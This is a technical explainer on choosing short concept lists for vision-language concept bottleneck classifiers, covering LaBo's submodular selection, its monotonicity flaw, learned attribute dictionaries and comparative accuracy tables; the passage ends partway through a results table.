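# Choosing small concept subsets for vision-language concept bottlenecks

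## What is a concept bottleneck built on a vision-language model, and why choose among concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "black cap" or "yellow bill", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The list is the bottleneck because all the information used to predict the class has to pass through it.

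Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though classifiers of this kind had existed for faces and animals since 2009. They trained one model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another to identify bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A user could correct a mistaken concept score and get a new prediction without retraining the model. Their best bird model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9% of test images compared with 17.5%. The larger drawback was that somebody had to annotate the training images with the concepts.

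From 2022 on, pretrained models took over that work. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, scores them. This approach helped the field grow quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveys just over 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, about half of them from 2025. But a language model can propose thousands of concepts in an afternoon, so the difficulty has moved from obtaining concepts to deciding which to keep.

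### From a photograph to a class

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. Inputs with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. Most work on vision-language bottlenecks uses CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered the similarity between that image and the other texts.

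The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$ it is

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

the dot product of the two vectors divided by their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1. Because CLIP accepts any short text, it can compare a photograph with a phrase that nobody ever attached to that photograph, and this is what makes it usable as a scorer of concepts.

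CLIP's text encoder turns each of the K concept phrases in the bottleneck into an embedding $t_i$, and an image's score for that concept is $s_i = \cos(v, t_i)$. The K scores form the concept score vector, which the rest of the model uses in place of the image. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, the starting point for much later work, and uses the plain dot product, which equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean score over the training images and divides by the standard deviation. Neither version needs concept labels.

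The last step is a linear layer with a weight $W_{y,i}$ for every class $y$ and concept $i$. It computes the sum $\sum_i W_{y,i}\, s_i$ for each class and outputs the class with the highest sum. LaBo trains only these weights.

This example uses a photograph of an arctic tern and a bottleneck of three concepts that LaBo selected for birds. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Concept score | Weight for arctic tern | Weight for horned lark | Weight for white pelican |
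|---|---|---|---|---|
| small white bird with a black cap | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| black line running through yellow face | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| bill is huge and yellow | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.278** | **0.194** | **0.208** |

The output is "arctic tern" mainly because of the black cap, which contributes 0.24 of the winning 0.278 in the table. If the bird stands against the light and the cap scores only 0.18, the sums become 0.182, 0.182 and 0.196, and the output changes to "white pelican". A person who can see the cap can correct the prediction by setting the cap's score back to 0.30.

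A concept bottleneck is usually compared with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on image embeddings with no concepts in between. On 200 species of birds, with all the training images, LaBo reached 81.9% accuracy and the linear probe 84.5%. With one training image per species, LaBo reached 54.2% and the probe 47.7%, presumably because the language model's descriptions made up for the missing photographs. If both steps of a bottleneck are linear, they combine into a single linear map of the image embedding, like the probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

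### Where the candidates come from

The candidate pool is the set of all concepts proposed before selection. LaBo's pool comes from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Yang and colleagues put each class name into five templates, which asked the model to describe the thing's general looks, appearance, colour, pattern or shape. They collected 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 US cents, or 100,000 sentences for 200 bird species.

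A smaller language model then cuts the sentences into short phrases, so that a sentence about a brown hen with a white chest yields "brown" and "white chest". The program finds class names with a string search and either deletes the phrase or replaces the name with a general word, such as "flower" for "orange dahlia", because a bottleneck containing the concept "hen" would not explain how the model recognises hens. LaBo keeps 50 of the remaining concepts per class by default. For the birds, that leaves 10,000 concepts after selection, which led Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) to look for a much shorter list in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*.

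Other prompts give other pools. Yan and colleagues asked which visual features distinguish a class in a photo and, for related classes, which features tell the members of the group apart. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the important features of a class, for things commonly seen around it, and for its superclasses. They followed this with a series of filters, which delete

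- phrases longer than 30 characters;
- phrases whose text embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to a class name;
- phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list;
- phrases that score low even on the training images that fit them best;
- phrases that their trained concept layer fails to reproduce.

These filters remove obviously useless phrases, but they compare each phrase with a fixed threshold and are not designed to produce a list of a particular length.

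Language model output is also noisy. GPT-3 described the computer device when the class "mouse" meant the animal. One of LaBo's three most heavily weighted concepts for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which no photograph of a bird can show. CLIP still returns a score for that phrase, and the linear layer will use the score if it helps classification.

Candidate concepts no longer come only from language models. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features have no names at first, so the method names them after selection. This pool, too, is far larger than any one task needs.

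### The selection problem

Write S for the candidate pool, M for its size, and K for the concept budget, the number of concepts the model may use. Selection then means finding the subset C of S that solves

$$\min_{C \subseteq S,\; |C| = K} \;\; \min_{f} \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(s_C(x)),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $s_C(x)$ is the vector of image $x$'s scores on the concepts in C, $f$ is the linear layer, $y$ is the correct class, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that penalises wrong predictions. In words: of all lists of length K, find the one on which the best linear layer makes the fewest and smallest errors.

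Trying every list is out of the question. The number of subsets is

$$\binom{M}{K} = \frac{M!}{K!\,(M-K)!}.$$

There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 concepts out of 100, and each choice needs its own linear layer. For 32 concepts out of 10,000, there are about $3.6 \times 10^{92}$ choices, and a computer that trained and tested a billion layers a second would need about $10^{76}$ years to try them all. LaBo divides the work by class, giving each of the N classes its own k concepts so that K = N × k, but choosing 50 out of 500 candidates for a single class still allows about $2.3 \times 10^{69}$ choices.

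Every practical method therefore replaces the exact problem with an easier one. LaBo, for instance, selects concepts using a separate quality score before it trains the linear layer. The score is higher for concepts that are specific to few classes and for lists that represent the whole pool.

One could also pick concepts at random, which does little harm when the list is long. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares random lists with lists ranked by an importance score, keeping list length and training procedure the same. On the 200 bird species, the ranked lists did better by 27.7 percentage points with 50 concepts and by 23.8 points with 100. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they did better by 4.6 points with 500 concepts and by 2.9 points with 1,000. The gap narrows on both datasets as the list grows, so selection matters mostly when the list is short.

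### Why a short list, and what it risks

A small concept budget makes it practical for a person to inspect the bottleneck. Knab and colleagues list explanation, correction and debugging as a bottleneck's advantages over an opaque classifier. All three depend on a person going through the concepts, and Yan and colleagues call it unrealistic to check thousands by hand. Stammer and colleagues likewise say that a person can check a few dozen concept names. This checking matters because a well-named concept may still track an accidental feature of the training images.

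Long lists also make correction harder because they contain near-duplicates. If "black cap", "black crown" and "dark top of the head" all affect the prediction, a person who corrects one score still has to find and correct the other two. In a list of 10,000 concepts, it is hard to find every duplicate and to be sure that none were missed.

High accuracy with thousands of concepts is also weak evidence that the concepts' meanings matter, because random words can classify about as well as the language model's descriptions once the list is long enough.

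A concept list can also omit a distinction the task needs. If two gulls differ only in leg colour and no concept mentions legs, the linear layer cannot use accurate concept scores to tell them apart. Knab and colleagues formally require that the image provide no further information about the class once the concept scores are known. When the list doesn't meet this requirement, either accuracy drops or the missing information enters the scores in some other way, a problem called leakage.

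Even a respectable concept list can fall far short of what is needed to identify a class. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the human attribute annotations of each bird photograph, without an image model. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models on the same birds is above 70%. Part of the shortfall is noise, since a single crowd worker annotated each image and could not always see the part in question. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a reference point and do not claim it is a ceiling. Still, noise seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

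Eight perfect yes-or-no concepts would be enough to distinguish 200 species, because they have 256 possible combinations of answers. More are needed in practice because real concepts are vague and overlapping, and CLIP scores them imperfectly. Yan and colleagues reached an accuracy of 31.7% on the 200 species with eight concepts and 60.3% with 32.

### Fewer concepts or fewer weights

Making a bottleneck compact can mean either choosing which concepts it includes or making its linear layer sparse. Sparsity forces most of the layer's weights to zero, so that each class depends on only a few of the included concepts.

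Oikarinen and colleagues shorten the concept list and also limit how many concepts each class uses. Their filtered list for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, and a penalty on the weights during training then leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, under 1% of the total. Someone who wants to know how the model recognises a lemon has to read only about 30 concepts, but vetting the whole model still means checking thousands of concepts and roughly 30,000 weights. Conversely, a list of 32 concepts with a dense linear layer fits on a page, but each of the 200 species uses all 32.

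Saying that a model "uses 30 concepts" can therefore mean 30 per class or 30 in total. The concept budget K always refers to the number of concepts in the bottleneck, regardless of how many have nonzero weights for a given class.

### The recurring datasets

Most experiments on concept selection use some of the same five image collections.

- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. Caltech, which hosts it, warns that some of its images also occur in ImageNet, so a network pretrained there may have trained on CUB's test images. Koh and colleagues cut the attributes to 112 and gave all birds of a species the same values by majority vote.
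- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 colour images in ten everyday classes such as cat, ship and truck. They are tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes.
- **CIFAR-100** has equally small images, 600 for each of 100 classes, and groups the classes into 20 superclasses; "trees", for example, covers maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.
- **ImageNet** is the large one. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document the annual competition that made it a standard. The version that Yang and colleagues use has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.
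- **Flowers-102** covers 102 kinds of flower common in the United Kingdom, with 40 to 258 images each, and TensorFlow's catalogue notes that several kinds look very similar. The catalogue's division has 1,020 training images, whereas Yang and colleagues train on 4,093, so accuracies on this dataset are comparable only between papers that divide it the same way.

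## How does submodular selection balance discriminability and coverage?

LaBo calculates its quality score separately for each class, using the CLIP embeddings of the candidate concepts and training images, and searches for the k concepts that maximize it. The score has to account for concepts that are too general, like "this is an animal", and concepts that repeat one already on the list, as "pink gills" repeats "gills are bright pink". Both examples come from Yang and colleagues' slides on the method.

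For a class $y$ with candidates $S_y$, the value of a list $C_y$ is

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{i \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(i, c).$$

The first sum is the discriminability of the listed concepts, and the second is the list's coverage of the candidates. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each sum counts.

### Discriminability

The discriminability score $D(c)$ starts from the mean concept score of a class. If $X_y$ is the set of training images of class $y$, $v_x$ the embedding of image $x$ and $t_c$ the embedding of concept $c$, then

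$$\mathrm{Sim}(y,c) = \frac{1}{|X_y|} \sum_{x \in X_y} v_x \cdot t_c.$$

LaBo divides each class's mean by the sum over all N classes, which gives shares that add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(y,c)}{\sum_{y'} \mathrm{Sim}(y',c)}.$$

The score is the negative entropy of these shares,

$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c)\, \log p(y' \mid c).$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. With natural logarithms, $D(c)$ equals $-\log N$ when the concept fits all classes equally well and would reach 0 if the whole distribution fell on one class.

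Suppose LaBo must choose two of four candidate concepts for the arctic tern, in a problem with three classes. The class means below are invented, but their size is typical of CLIP.

| Candidate | Arctic tern | Horned lark | White pelican | D(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black cap | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.0918 |
| top of the head is black | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.0938 |
| deeply forked tail | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.0954 |
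| breeds in the far north | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −1.0986 |

For "black cap" the means add up to 0.72, so the shares are 0.389, 0.306 and 0.306, and $D$ is about −1.092. "Breeds in the far north" describes something a photograph can't show. It fits all three classes equally well, so it gets the lowest possible value, $-\log 3 \approx -1.099$.

The formula for $D(c)$ does not include the class $y$ for which LaBo is selecting concepts. Yang and colleagues want concepts that fit many images of $y$ and few of other classes, but $D(c)$ is just as high when a concept stands out for the wrong class. The only link to $y$ is that GPT-3 produced the phrase when asked about $y$, and its answers were sometimes off topic. For example, one of LaBo's three most heavily weighted concepts for "horse" on CIFAR-10 is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which distinguishes trucks from the other nine classes.

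### Coverage

The coverage term uses only text. It depends on $\phi(i, c)$, the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of candidate $i$ and listed concept $c$. For every candidate in the pool, LaBo takes the similarity to the closest concept on the list, and coverage is the sum of these similarities.

Operations researchers call this the facility location function. It scores a set of warehouse locations by assigning each customer to the warehouse that serves it best, then adding up the value to all customers. Here the candidates are the customers and the selected concepts are the warehouses.

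These are invented text similarities for the four candidates:

| | black cap | top of the head is black | deeply forked tail | breeds in the far north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **black cap** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **top of the head is black** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **deeply forked tail** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **breeds in the far north** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A list containing only "black cap" has a coverage of 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 3.20. Adding "top of the head is black" raises coverage by only 0.10, because "black cap" already represents that phrase well. Adding "deeply forked tail" raises it by 0.30, and adding "breeds in the far north" raises it the most, by 0.40, because it is the least similar to "black cap". Selecting for coverage alone therefore tends to favor unusual phrases, whether or not they describe anything visible.

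Writers disagree on whether this function produces diversity. *FLoC* (2025), which uses it to select representative parts of long videos, says it penalises overlap. *Understanding Submodular Information Measure Based Objectives for Representation Learning* (2026) says it has no explicit diversity component. The second description is more exact, because a duplicate adds little to the score but incurs no penalty. If GPT-3 has produced 300 phrases about a bird's plumage and five about its feet, a second and third plumage phrase can easily add more coverage than the first phrase about feet.

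Yang and colleagues' formula for the term adds up the similarities, so a list can score well even if it represents one candidate poorly, as long as it represents the others well. They also describe the term as a "minimax" function that minimises the largest distance between a candidate and the list, which doesn't match the formula.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

A set function $F$ has diminishing returns if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For all sets $A \subseteq B$ and every item $v$ outside $B$,

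$$F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{v\}) - F(B).$$

A function with this property is submodular. It is monotone if adding items never lowers its value, so that $F(A) \le F(B)$ whenever $A \subseteq B$.

Coverage has both properties. Let $m_i(A)$ be the similarity between candidate $i$ and the closest concept on list $A$, with $m_i = 0$ for an empty list. Adding concept $v$ changes the coverage by

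$$\sum_{i \in S_y} \max\big(0,\; \phi(i, v) - m_i(A)\big).$$

None of these terms is negative, so coverage cannot fall as the list grows. If a longer list $B$ contains $A$, then $m_i(B) \ge m_i(A)$ for every candidate, so each term is the same or smaller for $B$, which means coverage has diminishing returns.

The argument needs nonnegative similarities, because otherwise the first concept could lower the coverage from its starting value of 0. *Information Templates* (2025) gives the same condition for facility location in general, as does *Facility Location* in the documentation of apricot, the software package that LaBo uses for selection. Cosines can be negative, but short English phrases about the same animal rarely have a negative cosine in CLIP, and rescaling the cosine to $(1+\phi)/2$ would prevent negative values.

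Finding the best list exactly is still too hard. As *FLoC* notes, maximising facility location is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. LaBo uses a greedy algorithm instead:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every remaining candidate, compute how much it would add to $F$.
3. Put the candidate that adds the most on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has k concepts.

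Choosing 50 concepts out of 500 this way takes only 23,775 such computations. By default, apricot uses a "lazy" version that needs fewer. Because of diminishing returns, a candidate can't add more now than it would have added at an earlier step, so the program can skip any candidate whose earlier figure is too low for it to be chosen.

Greedy selection can miss the best list, but in 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on how much it can lose. If $F$ is monotone and submodular and the empty list has value 0, the greedy list reaches at least

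$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

of the best possible value. For two concepts this is 75%, and for LaBo's usual 50 it is 63.6%. As k grows it approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63.2%.

Let $O$ be the best list and $A$ the greedy list so far. By monotonicity, adding all of $O$ to $A$ would bring the value to at least $F(O)$. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of the $k$ concepts in $O$ to $A$ separately sum to at least $F(O) - F(A)$, so at least one concept adds $1/k$ of that gap or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left.

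The guarantee concerns $F$ and not accuracy. A list with the highest possible $F$ could still classify badly if $F$ measured the wrong thing.

### The printed objective is not monotone

Yang and colleagues call their objective a monotone submodular function and use the theorem to justify the greedy algorithm. They are right that it is submodular, because each concept $c$ contributes a fixed number $D(c)$ no matter what else is on the list, and adding fixed numbers to coverage preserves diminishing returns.

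The objective is not monotone because $D(c)$ is never positive, so adding a concept can lower the value. In the tern example with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, "black cap" alone has the value 3.20 − 1.09 = 2.11. Adding "deeply forked tail" contributes 0.30 in coverage and −1.10 in discriminability, which lowers the value to 1.31. Adding any other second concept to "black cap" also lowers the value.

The effect is much larger with the weights in the paper. For the 200 bird species, $D(c)$ is close to $-\log 200$, or −5.3, and Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^7$. Every added concept then lowers the first sum by about 53 million. Coverage can add at most $\beta$ for each candidate in the pool, and $\beta$ was never above 1 on this dataset. As printed, the objective is highest for an empty list, and the theorem does not apply to it.

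The repair is to add $\log N$ to every concept's score:

$$D^{+}(c) = D(c) + \log N \;\ge\; 0.$$

The score of every list of k concepts then rises by exactly $\alpha k \log N$, so the best list of each length stays the best. At each greedy step, every remaining candidate's gain rises by $\alpha \log N$, so the algorithm makes the same choices and LaBo's selected lists need no correction. The new objective is monotone and submodular and gives the empty list the value 0, so the guarantee holds for it.

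The shifted score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the concept's shares and an even split. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so a concept that fits all classes equally well scores 0.

The repair works only if the list length is fixed. Otherwise, the shortest list would score best under the printed objective, and adding concepts would never worsen the score under the shifted one, so neither version can determine how many concepts a class needs.

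### How much weight discriminability needs

In the tern example, the shifted scores are 0.0068 for "black cap", 0.0049 for "top of the head is black", 0.0032 for "deeply forked tail" and 0 for "breeds in the far north". The differences in coverage are tens of times larger. With $\beta = 1$, the greedy algorithm picks "black cap" first at all three values of $\alpha$ below, but its second pick depends on $\alpha$. The table shows how much each remaining candidate would add.

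| Second concept | α = 1 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top of the head is black | 0.105 | 0.585 | **4.954** |
| deeply forked tail | 0.303 | **0.621** | 3.508 |
| breeds in the far north | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the discriminability term has almost no influence, and the list includes a phrase for something no photograph can show. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the term overwhelms coverage, and the list includes the black cap twice. Only values between about 31 and 121 give the sensible pair of cap and tail. At $\alpha = 100$, this is also the best of the six possible pairs, so the greedy algorithm finds the optimum in this case.

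The scores are so close together because CLIP gives almost any phrase a clearly positive similarity to almost any picture. If all the similarities in the example were 0.20 lower, "black cap" would have means of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02, and its $D$ would be −0.868 instead of −1.092. The differences between the classes would be the same, but $D^{+}$ would be 34 times as high. When the class means are close together, $D^{+}(c)$ is roughly half the square of the ratio of their standard deviation to their average, so a large common offset shrinks it quickly.

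With many classes, the score can favour broad concepts, although Yang and colleagues intend it to favour concepts that belong to only a few classes. A concept whose CLIP score averages 0.28 for one of 200 bird species and 0.22 for the other 199 has a shifted score of 0.00017. If it averages 0.28 for 100 species and 0.22 for the other 100, the shifted score is 0.0072, over 40 times higher. The formula therefore ranks a broad trait such as dark wings above a rare one unless the rare trait stands out much more sharply in CLIP's scores. Broad traits can still be useful for classification.

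So $\alpha$ has to be very large, and a good value for one dataset may not suit another. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^7$ on ten datasets and $10^8$ on ImageNet. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each combination of dataset and number of training images, with values between 0 and 100. In 11 of the 66 combinations the tuned $\beta$ was 0, so the method used only discriminability. Those 11 include all six combinations on ImageNet and three of the six on the bird dataset.

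If the published weights are taken at face value, coverage has little effect elsewhere too. A weight of $10^7$ turns even a shifted score of 0.00017 into 1,700, whereas coverage with $\beta = 1$ cannot exceed the number of candidates for the class. But the weights may not be on the scale of the printed formula. Schreiber's *Source code for apricot.functions.mixture* shows that apricot multiplies each function's contribution by its weight at every step, so any constant factor in the code changes the balance. The *LaBo* code page tells users to modify apricot's source code before running the selection. Anyone reusing the method should compare the actual sizes of the two terms on their own data rather than copy $\alpha$ from the paper.

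### Does the balance improve accuracy?

Yang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing concepts, generally with 50 per class, and averaged test accuracy over 11 datasets. "Similarity" means choosing the concepts with the highest $\mathrm{Sim}(y,c)$ for the class.

| Selection rule | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24 | 70.42 | 78.29 | 85.06 |
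| Similarity | 54.59 | 67.17 | 77.32 | 84.88 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 70.82 | 78.90 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 70.93 | 77.90 | 85.31 |
| Both | 63.03 | 71.88 | 79.10 | 85.71 |

Using both terms beats random selection by 3.8 percentage points with one training image per class, but by only 0.65 points with all the images. A linear layer trained on thousands of images can give a useless concept a low weight. With one image per class, it has little data to learn the weights from, so accuracy depends more on which concepts are selected.

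Discriminability alone does better than coverage alone with one training image, but worse with 16 or more. At 16 images, it falls slightly below random selection. This may be because the linear layer can learn from more training data which concepts to ignore, but it cannot use a concept that is missing from the list.

Choosing the concepts most similar to the class does 4.7 points worse than random selection with one image, probably for two reasons. First, the rule ignores the other classes. A phrase such as "small bird with feathers" might average 0.30 similarity for every species, and it would rank above "black cap", which averages 0.28 for terns and 0.22 for everything else. Second, the rule picks near-duplicates. If one phrase about black caps is close to the average tern photograph, its paraphrases are too, and they can fill much of the list. A random sample at least reflects the variety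 of the pool.

The combined rule may have had an advantage because only it had a balance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to tune. Yang and colleagues tuned this balance on separate labelled images, using ten per species for the birds even when the linear layer trained on one. With all training images, the combined rule's lead of 0.11 points over coverage alone is too small to mean much. Its two-point lead over discriminability alone with one image per species is more convincing, though part of it may also come from tuning.

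Later results support considering coverage. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks concepts by an importance score that has no coverage term, and on longer lists, random subsets did as well as the ranked ones or slightly better. The random subsets also left fewer images with no applicable concept, a more direct measure of coverage than similarity between phrases.

### Other things to select for

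Discriminability depends on labelled images, and with one image per class, each $\mathrm{Sim}(y,c)$ is computed from a single image. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds a third term that needs no labels, the standard deviation of a concept's scores over a collection of images. A phrase like "may not become apparent for years" gets nearly the same score for every image, so its standard deviation is low. Adding this term preserves monotonicity because standard deviations are never negative.

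They tested it on HAM10000, a dataset of photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 53.2% with one labelled image per class, but by only 0.5 points with two and 0.2 points with all the images. The term helped at every training size, but the one-image gain probably overstates its benefit, because results on so few images are erratic. In the same experiment, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 58.5% with two images per class to 44.9% with four. The term also helped with one image when Kim and colleagues computed it on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with accuracy reaching 48.5%.

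A concept can also be visible and discriminative but unreliable when the image quality is poor, and LaBo's objective has no term for this kind of stability. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) ranks concepts by how much their scores shift when images are corrupted, then retrains the linear layer on the concepts it keeps. In tests of three existing models on ImageNet and CUB, random lists of the same length as the ranked ones always did worse than the full list, so the benefit of the ranking came from which concepts it kept, not from having fewer of them.

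A more basic limitation is that $D(c)$ scores each concept separately. Two concepts can both score highly because they separate terns from pelicans, even though neither helps distinguish a tern from a similar gull. Coverage does not prevent this if the two phrases differ in wording. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) evaluates the candidates together. It arranges the classes in a tree and selects concepts for each branching point by training a logistic regression on the scores of all the candidates there, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero (the Lasso). It keeps the concepts whose remaining weights are largest in total. A concept that adds nothing to the others tends to lose its weight, even if it would score well alone. However, fitting a reliable classifier requires enough labelled images. Wang and Paschke suggest about 30 per class, whereas LaBo's selection showed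 its largest advantage with one.

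## How can training find a short list of attributes for all classes?

LaBo gives every class its own concepts, so its list for the 200 species of CUB must contain at least 200 concepts. Yan and colleagues, who call concepts attributes, wanted all the species to share a list of 8, 16 or 32. Each concept on such a list has to help classify many species, so scoring phrases separately is an even greater drawback.

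They solve this by postponing the choice of phrases. They first use ordinary gradient descent to train K vectors that need not correspond to any phrase, and then look for phrases that resemble the vectors.

### From free vectors to phrases

The method starts from a pool of GPT-3 phrases and their CLIP text embeddings. It then has four steps:

1. Create K vectors of the same length as CLIP's embeddings and score every training image on them, as if they were concepts. Train the vectors together with a linear layer that predicts the class.
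2. During this training, add a penalty for vectors that lie far from the pool's text embeddings.
3. Go through the vectors in order and replace each one with the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine with it, skipping phrases that an earlier vector has taken.
4. Score the images on the K phrases and retrain the linear layer on these scores, starting from its weights in step 1.

Yan and colleagues call the K vectors a dictionary. Most of their experiments use a CLIP model whose embeddings have 512 numbers, so training must learn 16,384 numbers for a dictionary of 32 vectors. CUB has about 6,000 training images.

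Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and $W$ the weights of the linear layer. For an image with embedding $v$, the class scores in step 1 are

$$z = W E v.$$

This is a linear probe with one restriction: everything it uses about the image has to fit into K numbers. The restriction doesn't determine which K vectors to use. For any invertible K × K matrix $A$,

$$(W A^{-1})(A E)\,v = W E v,$$

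so the dictionary $AE$ can give exactly the same predictions as $E$. Suppose one trained vector lies close to "black cap" and another close to "forked tail". Their sum and their difference would classify birds equally well, but no phrase means "black cap minus forked tail". The classification loss therefore gives no preference to vectors that have a phrase nearby.

The penalty in step 2 is meant to supply that preference. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

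$$d(e_j) = \sqrt{(e_j - \mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (e_j - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the pool's text embeddings and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance is relative to that variation. If the phrases have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.02 in another, a vector 0.2 away from the mean has a distance of 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Training adds the average distance of the K vectors, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss.

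The penalty keeps vectors in the region that phrases occupy, but it doesn't reward closeness to any particular phrase. It is smallest at the mean of the pool, where there may be no phrase. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) penalizes distance from individual words. Its penalty is 1 minus the average cosine between a trained vector and its five closest words in a candidate list. On CIFAR-10, a low weight on this penalty left the vectors so unlike any word that the result resembled random selection. With a high weight, training moved the vectors toward words that satisfied the penalty before it could find more useful ones. Both weights gave lower accuracy than a moderate one.

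### What a vector loses when it becomes a phrase

Take a trained vector $e$ and its replacement $t$, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. Then

$$v \cdot t = \rho\,(v \cdot e) + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,(v \cdot u),$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $e$. At a cosine of 0.8, the two coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6. The score on the phrase thus contains a weakened version of what training found useful, plus a good deal of something else. The retrained linear layer can subtract some of this unwanted part, but only if scores on the other phrases reveal it. With more phrases it has more to work with, and Yan and colleagues do find that long lists of phrases come close to a classifier that keeps its K free vectors.

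The order of replacement can cause a further loss. Suppose the first vector has a cosine of 0.80 with "black cap" and 0.79 with "dark crown", while the second has 0.78 with "black cap" and no more than 0.40 with anything else. If "black cap" replaces the first vector, the second is left with a cosine of at most 0.40, even though using "dark crown" for the first would have lowered its cosine by only 0.01. Assigning all the phrases jointly would avoid this.

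Step 3 also prevents only exact repeats. Six of the 32 phrases chosen for CUB mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". Another phrase begins "male mallards have a green head", which names one of the 200 species.

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, a different team (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reran the method with a larger CLIP model on eight datasets and compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe. The method trailed the probe by 1 to 4 percentage points on four datasets, including Flowers-102, and by 11 points on CUB (73.4% against 84.4%). On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose 50 classes are different combinations of 26 parts (beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings), it reached 28.9% and the probe 78.8%. The image embeddings evidently contained the information needed to tell these birds apart, but the scores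 on the selected phrases lost most of it. This comparison can't separate the effect of the phrases from that of the list's length.

### Learned lists against simpler rules

Yan and colleagues compared their method with four rules that choose phrases without using class labels. Uniform sampling picks phrases at random. K-means groups the text embeddings into K clusters and takes the phrase nearest the centre of each. SVD (singular value decomposition) finds the K directions that account for most of the text embeddings and takes the phrase most similar to each. The similarity rule takes the K phrases with the highest average score over all images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

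| Rule | CUB, K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | CIFAR-100, K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4.73 | 9.72 | 18.00 | 26.75 | 45.61 | 62.79 |
| SVD | 6.52 | 20.02 | 35.83 | 29.06 | 50.00 | 64.99 |
| Uniform | 7.02 | 25.98 | 40.58 | 28.07 | 47.14 | 64.34 |
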